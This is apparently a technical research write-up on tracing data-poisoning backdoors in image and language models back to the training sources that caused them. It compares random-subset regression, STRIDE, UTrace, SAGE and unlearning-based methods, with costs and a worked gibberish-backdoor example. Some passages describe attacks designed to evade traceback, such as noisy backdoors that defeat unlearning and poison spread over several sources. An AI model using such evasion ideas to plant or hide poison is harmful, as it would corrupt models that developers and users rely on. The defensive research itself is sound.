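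Lin and colleagues report such a test only for unpoisoned predictions. They removed the training images that their method had selected for a test image, and retrained six times. The model's average confidence fell, whereas removing random images of the same class had no such effect. The predicted label often stayed the same. They had expected this, since the method selects only the strongest contributors and many other images of the class still support the prediction. Removal should have a larger effect on a backdoor with few causes, but the result shows that a correct list can still omit some contributors.

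If the gibberish disappears, at least one suspect source was necessary for it. The others may still be clean, because removing a clean source alongside a poisoned one gives the same result. The developer can check by restoring each suspect source in turn while leaving out the other suspects. In the knockoff example at *q* = 0.2, the model should stay normal when only source 12 is restored, which would show that source 12 doesn't cause the gibberish by itself. If the gibberish persists without any of the suspect sources, the developer has to search the remaining sources, preferably by training new models on random subsets of them.

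Even if retraining removes the backdoor completely, the developer may still have missed a poisoned source. Suppose source 217 contains 250 poisoned documents and source 96 contains 80. By Souly and colleagues' figures, source 217 is enough to plant the backdoor, but source 96 is not. Source 96 would have almost no effect in any subset, so the regression would miss it. Removing source 217 would eliminate the backdoor, but the 80 documents would remain in the training data, and the attacker could restore the backdoor by adding more.

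The gibberish rate after retraining is also only an estimate. If none of 1,000 test prompts produces gibberish, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. The developer should therefore read the documents in the confirmed sources and search the rest of the data for similar ones. In this case, a phrase or format shared by the 250 documents in source 217 could lead them to the 80 in source 96.

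## What the training runs cost and what can replace them

Training the subset models takes nearly all the compute in an investigation. Scoring them and fitting the regression take little, so the total is roughly the number of models times the compute needed to train one.

Lin and colleagues set the number of models with the formula

*M* = *c* · *k* · log₂ *N*,

which has the same form as their error bound. In their main poisoning tests, the constant *c* ranged from 8 to 48. For 400 sources, log₂ *N* is 8.6. With one poisoned source and *c* = 12, the formula gives 104 models, close to the 100 in the running example. With five poisoned sources it gives 519. Lin and colleagues knew *k* because they had planted the poison themselves. A developer doesn't know it, and would have to add models in batches until the list of suspects stops changing.

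A common estimate of the compute for one training run is six operations per parameter per token. The table applies this estimate to the largest model that Dagli and colleagues trained and the largest in Souly and colleagues' study, which was trained on 260 billion tokens, the same number as in the running example. The figures assume that an H100, a graphics card common in AI training, sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and costs $3 an hour. At *p* = ½, a subset model makes one pass over half the data, so it costs half as much as a full run.

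| Model | Operations for a full run | H100-hours for a full run | H100-hours for 100 subset models | Cost of 100 subset models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.38 billion parameters, 18.2 billion tokens | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 105 | 5,200 | $16,000 |
| 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 2.0 × 10²² | 14,100 | 704,000 | $2.1 million |

Training 100 subset models at *p* = ½ costs as much as 50 full training runs, whatever the size of the model. For a model that takes a thousand times as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter one, the subset models would cost about $2 billion. Training them in parallel would save time but wouldn't reduce the cost.

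### Starting from the finished model

*Warm-starting* means fine-tuning the finished model on each subset instead of training a model from scratch. Lin and colleagues usually fine-tuned for the number of steps in one pass over the full data. On CIFAR-10, this cut the time per model from 108.5 seconds to 7.9. They used only warm-starting for their largest experiments, because training from scratch would have taken too much compute.

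Retraining measures whether a subset of the data can create the backdoor. A warm-started model already has the backdoor, so warm-starting measures whether the subset can maintain it. Lin and colleagues therefore chose a learning rate high enough to erase most of the poison's effect when the subset contained little or no poison. In practice, they looked for a rate that lowered the validation accuracy of most subset models by roughly 20%.

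With 50 poisoned images, warm-starting found 77.6% of them, compared with 54.4% for the same number of models trained from scratch, and precision was about 97% for both. With 20 poisoned images, warm-starting found only 0.8%, compared with 58.8% for training from scratch, which Lin and colleagues attribute to noise. Using six times as many warm-started models raised recall to 64.8%. At the training times above, those models take about 33 hours to train, compared with 75 hours for training from scratch, so warm-starting cut training time by only a little more than half.

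Language models usually go through their pretraining data about once, so fine-tuning for another full pass would cost as much as training from scratch. Fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter model on 13 billion tokens per subset would cost a tenth as much, but that may be too few tokens for it to forget the backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that behaviours planted during pretraining can survive later safety training. If models fine-tuned without source 217 still write gibberish 85% of the time, all the scores will be alike and the regression won't identify the source. A higher learning rate might erase the backdoor, but it could also damage the model so badly that it writes gibberish with or without the phrase.

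The developer can test for this first by fine-tuning the finished model once on data they trust. If the backdoor persists, warm-starting will not work at that training length and learning rate. If the developer saved earlier versions of the model during training, they can instead start from the last one without the backdoor. The subset models would then have to learn the behaviour instead of forgetting it, although the saved version may already have trained on some of the poison.

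### Smaller models

The developer could also train a smaller model on each subset, assuming that the same source causes the behaviour in both the small model and the large one. This assumption seems reasonable for a simple backdoor, since Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of poisoned documents at every model size.

Because the number of documents matters, the developer should use a smaller model but keep all the text in each subset. Training 100 models of 600 million parameters this way would cost about $98,000, a 22-fold saving. Training them on a random 5% of that text would increase the saving to more than 400-fold, but would leave only 12 or 13 of source 217's 250 poisoned documents. Even if it trains on all the poisoned documents, a small model may be incapable of complicated behaviour, such as sabotaging a long programming task.

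Halder and colleagues provide some evidence on how sensitivity to poison varies with model size, although they did not study backdoors. They pretrained language models of several sizes with a controlled share ε of corrupted tokens, and compared each with a clean model that had the same architecture, amount of data and training schedule. Their outcome, Δ, was the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. It approximately followed a power law:

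Δ ≈ *C* · ε^*a*.

On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope *a* and an intercept set by *C*. At equivalent points in training, both the slope and the intercept increased with model size. Both also drifted as a 774-million-parameter model continued to train.

So no single factor converts a small model's response into a large one's. Suppose the small model has *C* = 1 and *a* = 0.8, and the large one has *C* = 3 and *a* = 1.1 (invented values). At a poison rate of 10%, perplexity rises by 16% in the small model and 24% in the large one. At 0.1%, it rises by 0.40% in the small model and 0.15% in the large one, so the small model is more sensitive at that rate.

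The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, which is surprising because Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent should be 2 if the training loss changes smoothly with ε. In that case, a little poison moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The clean model is at the minimum of the clean loss, where the slope is zero, so the loss rises in proportion to ε².

Their explanation is that models learn partly from rare, extreme examples, and that training in effect limits how much any one example can contribute. Raising this limit, τ, preserves more of what the model learns from rare clean examples but also gives the poison more influence. They solve this trade-off exactly in a simplified regression model, where *q* describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer. If the ratio of parameters to data stays fixed as ε falls, the extra error at the best τ scales as ε^(*q*/(*q*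 + 2)). If data is very plentiful relative to parameters, it scales as ε^(2 − 2/*q*).

For *q* = 2 the exponents are ½ and 1, so halving the poison reduces the error by 29% when data is limited and by 50% when it is plentiful. With limited data, the poison affects few parameters, but those parameters have little clean data to offset it. With plentiful data, the poison reaches every parameter but is highly diluted. A small stand-in trained on the large model's full dataset has more data per parameter, so it may behave more like the plentiful-data case even if the large model behaves like the limited-data one.

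Halder and colleagues argue that training time acts like τ in real language models. Some combinations of parameters have little effect on the loss, so the model learns them slowly, and a small amount of poison can shift them far. Longer training therefore increases the influence of both the poison and the clean data. In this account, the exponent starts near 1 in models of all sizes, then falls in smaller models and rises in larger ones. The argument depends on assumptions about training that Halder and colleagues say they have not established.

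Souly and colleagues' result is more relevant to tracing a backdoor, because they measured whether the attack worked. Halder and colleagues measured general damage, at higher poison rates than are usual in backdoor research. Their findings are still a good reason to train the small models to a comparable stage and to use those models to rank sources rather than estimate effect sizes. The developer can train two or three large models on subsets already used for small ones and check whether the scores agree. The final test, removing the suspected sources and retraining, should use the full-sized model.

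### When the suspect data is fine-tuning data

If the backdoor came from fine-tuning data, the developer can keep the pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning for each subset. This is exactly equivalent to full retraining if the fine-tuning follows the original recipe. Lin and colleagues did this for one image attack on models that reuse a pretrained network, retraining only the last layer on each subset.

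The saving is large because fine-tuning sets are small. With 20 million tokens of fine-tuning data, training 100 subset versions of the 13-billion-parameter model would take 54 H100-hours, or about $160. Before relying on this, the developer should score the pretrained model. If it already writes gibberish in response to the phrase, at least some of the poison was in the pretraining data, and the subset models would have to forget that behavior, as with warm-starting.

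The developer can also train an *adapter*, a small set of new parameters, and leave the original ones unchanged. This avoids about a third of the computation and much of the memory use, and 100 adapters take up far less space than 100 full models. If the company fine-tuned its released model in full, however, training an adapter only approximates full fine-tuning, and the adapter may learn the backdoor less strongly. Training one adapter on all the fine-tuning data would show whether the backdoor still appears.

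### Gradient-based estimates

Gradient methods estimate the effect of removing data from calculations on the finished model, without retraining. The best-known is the *influence function*. Suppose the model's parameters minimise its average loss over *n* training examples. Removing example *z* then changes the outcome score *Q* by approximately

(1/*n*) · ∇*Q*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*).

Here ∇ℓ(*z*) is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the parameters, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Together they give an estimate of how much the parameters would change if the example were removed, and the gradient ∇*Q* converts that change into a change in the score. The developer estimates a source's effect by adding up the estimates for its examples.

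Dagli and colleagues object that the formula assumes a fully trained model whose loss is bowl-shaped near the solution, which is not true of deep networks. The formula can also miss backdoors because it approximates leave-one-out effects. If these effects are close to zero for every poisoned document, their sum is also close to zero, even if removing the whole source would eliminate the backdoor. In Lin and colleagues' attack with 20 poisoned images, only two of the poisoned images were among the 190 training images with the highest influence scores.

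They also tested Representer Points, which scores a training example by how similar the network's internal features are for that example and for the test input, multiplied by a gradient-based weight for the example's importance to the model. They tuned its main setting using their knowledge of which images were poisoned, which a real defender would not have. At equal recall, its precision was then 99.9% on the attack with 50 poisoned images, compared with 96.9% for their own method, and 68.9% on the attack with 20, compared with 95.3%. A setting that worked well for one attack worked badly for the other. At the default setting, it tended to select many of the same images regardless of the test input.

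### STRIDE

To imitate training on subsets, Dagli and colleagues' method, STRIDE, learns 1,000 adjustments to the finished model, called *steering operators*, one for each random subset. A network shared by all the operators compresses the model's internal activations *h* at a late layer into 32 numbers, *B*(*h*). A matrix *a*ₖ specific to subset *k* converts these into a change in the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes next-token probabilities:

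adjusted logits = original logits + *B*(*h*)*a*ₖ.

Three losses guide the training of the operators:

- Fidelity: the adjustment should improve the model's predictions on text from the subset.
- Stability: it should leave predictions on random text from outside the subset nearly unchanged.
- Linearity: the responses to the 1,000 operators should be close to a sum of separate effects of the training examples.

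To attribute a new text, the developer applies every operator and records how much each one reduces the model's loss on that text. LASSO then divides these 1,000 reductions among the training examples. Dagli and colleagues set the penalty at 80% of the level that would make every coefficient zero, which helps explain why STRIDE returns such short lists.

The main measure is the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, here over 256 test subsets. On the 1.38-billion-parameter model, STRIDE scored 0.167, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the ranks. Removing the fidelity loss lowered the score to 0.016, removing the stability loss lowered it to 0.061, and removing the linearity loss lowered it to 0.092. The best competing method that could run at this size, a text-similarity measure called GTE, scored 0.128. STRIDE also led at the three smaller sizes. On four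 fine-tuning datasets, it came first on two and second to a method called AirRep on one. On the fourth, FLAN, it scored 0.193, below AirRep (0.211) and a third method (0.197).

The claim that STRIDE is over 12 times faster than the strongest baselines comes from a comparison with AirRep at the largest model size. STRIDE took 9.9 hours for 500 queries. Dagli and colleagues extrapolated a time of 116.1 hours for AirRep because the full run was not feasible. These times make STRIDE 11.7 times faster, slightly less than claimed. STRIDE was also about five times faster than LoGRA, a gradient method, but about three times slower than GTE. Training 100 subset models of that size would take over 500 times as long as running STRIDE.

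Dagli and colleagues came closest to testing for poisoning when they searched for leaked benchmark problems. They fine-tuned a 500-million-parameter model on web text containing between 22 and 68 problems from the MATH benchmark, each copied 100 times. The resulting models solved 82–90% of the leaked problems but only 10–12% of the others. The researchers then checked whether STRIDE or LoGRA placed a leaked problem's training copy among its 100 highest or 100 lowest scores. STRIDE did so for 32.6% of the leaked problems, LoGRA for 62.1%, and at least one of the two for 74.2%.

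Even 32.6% may overstate STRIDE's performance, because a copy counted as found if its score was among the lowest 100, and STRIDE's lowest score is zero, which means no estimated effect. The test was also easier than tracing a backdoor because the query was identical to the leaked text, whereas a prompt that sets off a backdoor may share only the trigger with the poison.

STRIDE's operators probably cannot show what removing a source would do. Dagli and colleagues write in their introduction that they fit the operators to responses from actual retraining, but they write in their description of the method that it needs no retrained models, and none of the three losses uses one. Each operator instead learns to make a model trained on all the data better at predicting one subset. If that model already writes gibberish whenever the phrase appears, emphasizing source 217 will barely change its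 answer, even though removing source 217 would change it completely.

The operators may also never train on the poison. With the settings that Dagli and colleagues list, the fidelity loss uses 16 examples at each of 10,000 steps, or 160,000 in total. Their largest dataset has about 11.4 million examples, so the loss uses at most 1.4% of them. If 250 poisoned documents were each a single example, the loss would use three or four of them. The dataset in the test with leaked problems had only about 22,600 examples, so the loss would have used most of them several times.

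One of Dagli and colleagues' own checks is also discouraging. They took the examples that STRIDE rated most influential for a text, trained the model on them for one step, and compared the gain in the text's log probability with the gain from training on random examples. By their formula, a negative difference means that the selected examples helped less than random ones, although they interpret it as success. In any case, the differences were small, and for two of the four models the sign depended on the number of examples.

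Before training, a developer could plant a harmless backdoor in one known source, then later check whether STRIDE or another substitute identifies that source. The planted backdoor should resemble the suspected attack in the number of poisoned documents and the type of trigger, because finding an easier backdoor would be weak evidence that the method can find the suspected one.

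## How well planted poison has been recovered

The most direct evidence of the method's accuracy comes from Lin and colleagues, who planted poison in six training sets and checked whether the regression could find it. In three sets, each training image counted as its own source. Two of these were the CIFAR-10 sets with a red-square trigger, one with 50 triggered images and the other with 20. The third used Poison Frogs, an attack that keeps the labels correct and changes the images too slightly for a person to notice.

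The other three sets had sources with many examples each, like the company's:

- EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each of 3,578 writers was a source. The ten poisoned sources held copies of one innocent writer's images, all labelled as sixes.
- ImageNet. Photographs from the same web address formed a source, and addresses with fewer than ten images were pooled into one. Five of the 5,025 sources contained a total of 100 images with a watermark as the trigger, out of about 1.2 million.
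- Amazon book reviews. The model judged from the text whether a review was favourable. Eleven of the 1,000 sources contained a total of 1,030 reviews with the trigger, a neutral sentence, out of about a million. Only seven of the sources were single users, and the rest were random groups of users.

Each regression was meant to explain one test example that the attack had made the model misclassify, and the outcome score was the model's confidence in the attacker's label. The table gives precision and recall averaged over several such examples. The model counts are calculated from *M* = *c* · *k* · log₂ *N* and rounded, using the constant *c* that the paper reports for each test, except for ImageNet, where the paper gives the count as 739.

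| Dataset | Training | Sources (*N*) | Poisoned (*k*) | Models (*M*) | Models per source | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | last layer only | 4,960 | 10 | 980 | 0.20 | 96.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 poisoned | from scratch | 50,000 | 50 | 12,500 | 0.25 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 poisoned | warm-started | 50,000 | 50 | 18,700 | 0.37 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned | from scratch | 49,970 | 20 | 2,500 | 0.05 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
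| CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned | warm-started | 49,970 | 20 | 15,000 | 0.30 | 99.0% | 64.8% |
| EMNIST | from scratch | 3,578 | 10 | 1,900 | 0.53 | 100% | 78.9% |
| ImageNet | warm-started | 5,025 | 5 | 739 | 0.15 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Amazon reviews | warm-started | 1,000 | 11 | 2,600 | 2.6 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

Precision, which matters most to a developer who may have to accuse a vendor, was at least 95% in every test. However, Lin and colleagues averaged precision only over regressions that flagged at least one source.

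Knockoffs account for some of the precision. On the warm-started models with 50 poisoned images, LASSO alone had a precision of 76.4% and a recall of 89.6%. Adding knockoffs raised precision to 97.5% and lowered recall by 2.5 points. On ImageNet and the book reviews, LASSO alone had a precision of at least 97.9%.

Recall was much less consistent. On ImageNet it was 78%, so an average list contained about four of the five poisoned sources. On EMNIST it was also only 79%, even though the poisoned sources were unusually large, with 660 images each compared with about 70 from the average writer.

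A company might do somewhat better by averaging over many prompts, since each score here came from a single example.

### Models needed when there are few sources

The review test used more than two models per source. Leave-one-out would have needed only 1,000 retrainings, but it might have found nothing, because ten poisoned sources would have remained in the training data each time.

The method needs fewer models per source as the number of sources grows. With 11 poisoned sources and the same *c* of 24, it needs 2.6 models per source for 1,000 sources, 0.35 for 10,000, and 0.04 for 100,000. For the company's 400 sources, the formula gives 207 models if one source is poisoned. If two are, it gives 415, which is more than one model per source.

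These figures probably overstate the minimum number of models needed. The review models were warm-started, which makes the scores noisier, and the test aimed for high recall. When Lin and colleagues used smaller values of *c*, and so fewer models, recall fell, but precision stayed high with knockoffs.

For ten sources, the random-subset method needs 40 models even with *c* = 12 and only one poisoned source, four times as many as leave-one-out. A developer with so few sources should probably try leave-one-out first, then random subsets if no single removal changes the behaviour.

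### Several attacks, and poison within groups

Lin and colleagues planted three simultaneous backdoors in CIFAR-10, each using 20 poisoned images. They tested 20 misclassified pictures per backdoor and counted a selected image as correct only if it belonged to that backdoor. Precision was 96.3%, 97.4% and 97.1%, and recall was 65.5%, 89.5% and 71.3%. Recall differed even though each backdoor had the same number of poisoned images, so the amount of poison alone does not determine how much of it the method will find.

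In the two-level test on Amazon reviewers, ten of the poisoned reviewers were in one group of about 1,000 and five were in another. The regression needed fewer models to identify the two groups than to identify the reviewers inside them. A developer who can train only a few models may therefore learn which vendor supplied the poison without learning which contributor wrote it.

The single-level regression identified no reviewers in that test, but it had few models for a problem of that size. With 15 poisoned reviewers among 307,159, the 1,588 models give a *c* of about 6, while the tests in the table used between 8 and 48. More models might have helped, so the result shows that the two-level design needs fewer models but not that the single-level design cannot work.

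### Methods that need only one trained model

Training hundreds of models is hard to justify if a method that examines a single model works as well. Lin and colleagues compared their method with two single-model methods.

SCAn (Tang et al., 2021) looks for outliers by clustering the examples in each class by their activations in the network's last hidden layer, then flagging the cluster that contains less of a trusted clean set. This clean set is by default a tenth the size of the training data, while random-subset regression needs no verified clean examples.

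On the CIFAR-10 sets, SCAn flagged every poisoned image, but its precision was 2.1% with 50 poisoned images and 0.9% with 20. Lin and colleagues modified it to rank the images, to compare the two methods at about the same recall. With 50 poisoned images, the modified version matched the regression, with a precision of 96.4%. With 20, its precision was 11.1%, compared with 95.3% for the regression.

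SCAn did better on the sets with larger sources. On both EMNIST and ImageNet, it identified all the poisoned sources and no clean ones, while the regression missed about a fifth of the poisoned sources. Lin and colleagues attribute SCAn's improvement to the larger number of poisoned images. When they gave SCAn extra poisoned images on CIFAR-10, it began to work at a total of 104 in one set and 300 in the other. Its performance near the threshold was erratic in the first set, where it failed again at 108 and recovered at 109.

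SCAn also computes an anomaly index meant to show whether a class contains poison, but the index exceeded its threshold only on EMNIST. This is less of a problem for a developer who has already seen the backdoor. A more serious problem is that SCAn could not distinguish the three simultaneous backdoors, even when there was enough poison for it to exclude the clean images.

The other method was Representer Points, the gradient-based similarity score. At the same recall as the regression, its precision was 100% on EMNIST and 85.9% on ImageNet, with the setting tuned on the known answers. Tuning mattered far less here than for single images. All three settings that Lin and colleagues list gave 100% precision on EMNIST, and the listed settings gave between 80.8% and 85.9% on ImageNet.

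The regression therefore had its clearest advantage when there were few poisoned examples and each was its own source. When whole sources were poisoned, the methods that need less compute sometimes did as well or better. A developer with a labelled training set should try those methods before training hundreds of models, and can then use random subsets to test whether the flagged sources cause the behaviour.

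### Clustering and unlearning

Another approach starts with all the training data and eliminates the parts not responsible for the attack. *Traceback of Data Poisoning Attacks in Neural Networks* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a system, later known as Poison Forensics. It needs the trained model, the full training data and one misclassified input.

The system first clusters the training examples by their effect on the model's parameters. It then *unlearns* one cluster, adjusting the trained model to behave roughly as if it had never trained on those examples. If the model is at least as confident in the attacker's answer as before, the system treats the cluster as clean and discards it. It repeats this until it cannot discard anything else, and the remaining examples are the suspected poison.

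Shan and colleagues report a precision of over 98.4% and a recall of over 96.8% across six types of attack, on images and malware detection. The poisoned examples had wrong labels in three of the attacks and correct labels in the rest. These figures are higher than most of those for random subsets, but the two studies used different attacks and amounts of poison, so the comparison does not show which method is better. Shan and colleagues also tried influence functions on a simple CIFAR-10 backdoor, where precision and recall were below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics cards.

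Poison Forensics identifies individual examples, so the developer needs source labels only at the end, to look up where those examples came from. Training on random subsets requires the labels from the start, but it measures the effect of actually training without a source, which Poison Forensics only approximates through unlearning.

Attackers can exploit that approximation. In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) designed attacks on Camel, a related system that unlearns each data owner's examples in turn and checks whether the misclassification disappears. One of their backdoors maps each class to a different wrong class and adds random labels to the poison. This makes the model less confident in the attacker's answer, and unlearning a clean owner's data can also disturb that answer, which makes the clean owner look suspicious.

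In one test, one of ten data owners was poisoned and the owners were ranked by suspicion. The score was the reciprocal of the poisoned owner's rank, so first place scores 1 and fifth place scores 0.2. Unlearning averaged 0.32 against this attack, barely above the 0.29 expected from a random ranking. Actually retraining the model would avoid the errors of approximate unlearning, although noisy labels could still make the outcome score less informative.

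### Tracing poison to data owners

Rose and colleagues' own method, UTrace, addresses a problem closer to the company's because it ranks whole sources. They designed it for private collaborative training, in which organisations such as hospitals train a model together without revealing their data to one another.

UTrace compares gradients. Let *ẑ* be the misclassified input with the attacker's answer as its label, and let *z* be a training example. The score of *z* is

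Σₜ ηₜ · cos(∇ℓ(θₜ; *z*), ∇ℓ(θₜ; *ẑ*)),

where θₜ is a version of the model saved at step *t* of training and ηₜ is the learning rate at that step. A high score means that training on *z* pushed the model in the direction that made the attacker's answer more likely. An owner's score is the average of its *k* highest-scoring examples (this *k* is unrelated to the number of poisoned sources).

Using only the highest scores prevents clean data from hiding a small amount of poison. If source 217 held 650,000 documents, 250 poisoned ones would hardly change the average score over all of them, but they could fill the top 32. On CIFAR-10, using the top 32 scores worked well for several attacks. Using fewer than 16 worked less well, and when a very large number were used, the clean images outweighed the poison.

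Most experiments had ten data owners, one to four of whom were poisoned. Rose and colleagues set the threshold for flagging an owner using models trained without poison, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The table shows the share of poisoned owners that each method flagged on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | UTrace, one poisoned owner | UTrace, four | Unlearning, one poisoned owner | Unlearning, four |
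|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (visible trigger, wrong labels) | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Subpopulation (wrong labels on one subgroup) | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Witches' Brew (correct labels, one target image) | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent (correct labels, hidden trigger) | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |
| Noisy backdoor designed to defeat unlearning | 99.8% | 90.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

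UTrace wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of the clean owners in all of these cases. With BadNets and one poisoned owner, unlearning had a perfect detection rate but wrongly flagged 2.5% of the clean owners.

Accusations became rarer as more owners joined the attack, but the rankings often remained good. In the Witches' Brew attack with four poisoned owners, UTrace accused nobody but ranked a poisoned owner first every time. This is probably because the threshold applies to standardised scores, which measure how much an owner stands out from the rest. If poisoned owners score 1 and clean ones 0, a single poisoned owner among ten is 3 standard deviations above the average, but four among ten are each only 1.2 standard deviations above it. A developer who only needs to decide whom to investigate first can use the ranking without the threshold.

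Unlike the other methods, UTrace needs either versions of the model saved at points during training or the gradients of every training example at those points. But it needs no retraining, and if the gradients are stored, it can run without the training data. Rose and colleagues make the gradients smaller by using only the network's last layers and compressing each gradient with a random projection.

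For the company's 13-billion-parameter model, this would require roughly one forward pass over the data per saved version. A forward pass uses about a third of the compute of training, so ten versions would use as much compute as 3.3 full training runs, compared with 50 for 100 subset models. Storing 1,000 two-byte numbers per version for each of 260 million documents would take 5.2 terabytes for all ten versions.

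The developer has to choose which versions of the model to save before knowing about the attack. If the model learns the backdoor between two widely spaced versions, the saved versions may miss the most informative part of training. UTrace also assumes that the poison's gradients point in the same direction as the attacker's goal, and Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might get around this assumption. The random-subset method does not need it, because the outcome score comes from models that have finished training.

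### Searching from a few verified examples

A developer who has already found some of the poison can search for similar examples. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) does this for images, using 22 verified examples from the poisoned training set: two clean ones from each of ten classes, and two poisoned ones.

They first train a separate network on other pictures to place similar images close together. For a candidate image, let *s*ⱼ be its cosine similarity to verified example *j*, and let *g*ⱼ be 1 if that example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The estimated probability that the candidate is poisoned is

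Σⱼ exp(τ*s*ⱼ) *g*ⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ*s*ⱼ).

The number τ controls how much the closest examples dominate. SAGE removes the candidate if the result is at least 0.5. Because clean examples outnumber poisoned ones ten to one, the candidate has to be noticeably closer to the poison to be removed. With τ = 13, one of the values Han and colleagues report, the difference in similarity must be about 0.18.

On CIFAR-10, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images, all correctly labeled, in each of nine attack settings. But between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found 126 of 250 poisoned images, and about a third of the images it removed were clean. It was less effective against four backdoor attacks, lowering their success rates from 90–94% to 13–46%. When the verified clean examples were not spread evenly over the classes, SAGE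 removed at least 1,500 clean images.

Precision would be lower with fewer poisoned images. In one setting, SAGE removed all 500 poisoned images and about 350 of the 49,500 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 0.7%. At the same rate with 50 poisoned images, only about one in eight of the removed images would be poisoned.

Counting flagged examples would not necessarily identify a poisoned source either. If a text version of SAGE had the same error rate and source 217 held 650,000 documents, it would flag about 4,550 clean documents and 250 poisoned ones in that source. An equally large clean source would have only about 5% fewer flagged documents, and ordinary differences in style between websites could easily change the count by more than that.

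SAGE does not need the trained model, the planted behaviour or source labels, and it takes about four minutes to check 50,000 images. It does need verified poison, which can be hard to obtain. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of image poisons that left the labels intact. If 1% of the images are poisoned and inspectors recognise 14% of those, they would have to check about 1,400 random images to find two poisoned ones. Training on random subsets could narrow the search to a suspicious source, and the developer could then use any poison found there to look for similar examples elsewhere.

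Han and colleagues' experiments also show that a defence can stop an attack without finding most of its poison. In one setting, SAGE and an older defence called EPIC each reduced the attack's success rate from 95% to 5%. SAGE removed about 900 images, including 480 of the 500 poisoned ones. EPIC removed about 20,000 images, or 40% of the training set, but only 60 of them were poisoned. A developer who looked only at the success rate would think that EPIC had found the cause.

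### From classifiers to language models

None of these experiments used random subsets to trace poison in a model that generates text. The closest is Lin and colleagues' review test, where a small recurrent network gave each review one of two labels. Rose and colleagues also tested a text classifier, which labelled film reviews as positive or negative. When writing style triggered the backdoor, UTrace identified 81% of the owners whose data was poisoned, compared with 5% for unlearning.

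The high recall on book reviews is encouraging, because only about 0.1% of the reviews were poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary sentence. But a generated answer is harder to score than a choice between two labels, and Lin and colleagues knew the attacker's label from the start. Each poisoned source in their review test also contained about 94 poisoned reviews out of roughly 1,000, whereas less than 0.1% of source 217 is poisoned in the company's case.

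A direct test on fine-tuning data would take about 280 H100-hours and cost about $840 at the prices assumed earlier. A researcher could plant a backdoor in five of 400 sources totalling 20 million tokens, then fine-tune a 13-billion-parameter model on 519 random subsets, the number the formula gives for *c* = 12. The same test on pretraining data would cost about $500,000 even with models of 600 million parameters.

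## When poisoned sources substitute for, need or strengthen one another

In the running example, source 217 causes the gibberish by itself. If an attacker spreads the poison over several sources, each one's effect depends on which others are present. The sources may substitute for one another, so removing one changes nothing. They may also need one another, so none has any effect alone. A clean source can also strengthen the poison in another source. The average marginal effect is well defined in all these cases, but it can be too small to detect, and it can be large for a source whose owner did nothing wrong.

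### Attacks that need a minimum number of sources

Suppose *k* sources contain equal amounts of poison, and the outcome score is 1 if at least *t* of them are in the subset and 0 otherwise. Adding one poisoned source then changes the score only if exactly *t* − 1 of the other *k* − 1 are already there. At inclusion probability *p*, the effect of each poisoned source is the chance of that happening:

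C(*k* − 1, *t* − 1) · *p*ᵗ⁻¹ · (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ᵗ.

With five poisoned sources, the effects are as follows.

| Sources the attack needs (*t*) | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 | Average over all *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any one suffices) | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 5 (all are necessary) | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.20 |

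If any one of the five poisoned sources is enough for the attack, each source matters only when the other four are absent, which happens in one subset in 16 at *p* = 0.5. If the attack needs all five, each matters only when the other four are present, which is equally rare. The coefficients are therefore the same in both cases, but the average score distinguishes them, at 0.97 when one source is enough and 0.03 when all five are needed. In either case, only about three of 100 subset models would behave differently from the rest, so a chance result in one of them could hide a poisoned source.

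### Why a spread-out attack takes more models to trace

The last column of the table is the same in every row. If *p* is uniform between 0 and 1, the average effect is

∫₀¹ C(*k* − 1, *t* − 1) *p*ᵗ⁻¹ (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ᵗ d*p* = 1/*k*,

whatever the value of *t*. This is the Shapley value: the poisoned sources together raise the score from 0 to 1, and since they are equal, each gets a share of 1/*k*. The effect of each source is 0.20 with five poisoned sources and 0.05 with 20.

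A weaker effect requires a more precise estimate. Lin and colleagues' error bound, *C*√(*k* log *N* / *M*), guarantees a correct ranking only if it is less than half of a poisoned source's coefficient, which is now 1/(*k*√*v*). Solving for the number of models gives

*M* > 4*C*²*v* · *k*³ log *N*.

Lin and colleagues instead state that the number of models grows with *k* log *N*, which is correct for a fixed error, but here the tolerable error shrinks as *k* grows. The bound is also conservative. If the standard error of each estimate falls with the square root of *M*, the number of models grows with *k*² log *N*. Going from one poisoned source to five would then take 25 times as many models, compared with 125 times by the bound and five times by *k* log *N*.

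Lin and colleagues' tests are roughly consistent with the number of models needed growing in proportion to *k*², where *k* is the number of poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, recall was similar with 20 poisoned images (58.8%) and 50 (54.4%), but the test with 50 used five times as many models trained from scratch. The expected increase would be 2.5 times if the number of models grew in proportion to *k*, and 6.25 times if it grew in proportion to *k*². This is only one comparison, and the researchers didn't choose the numbers to test the scaling.

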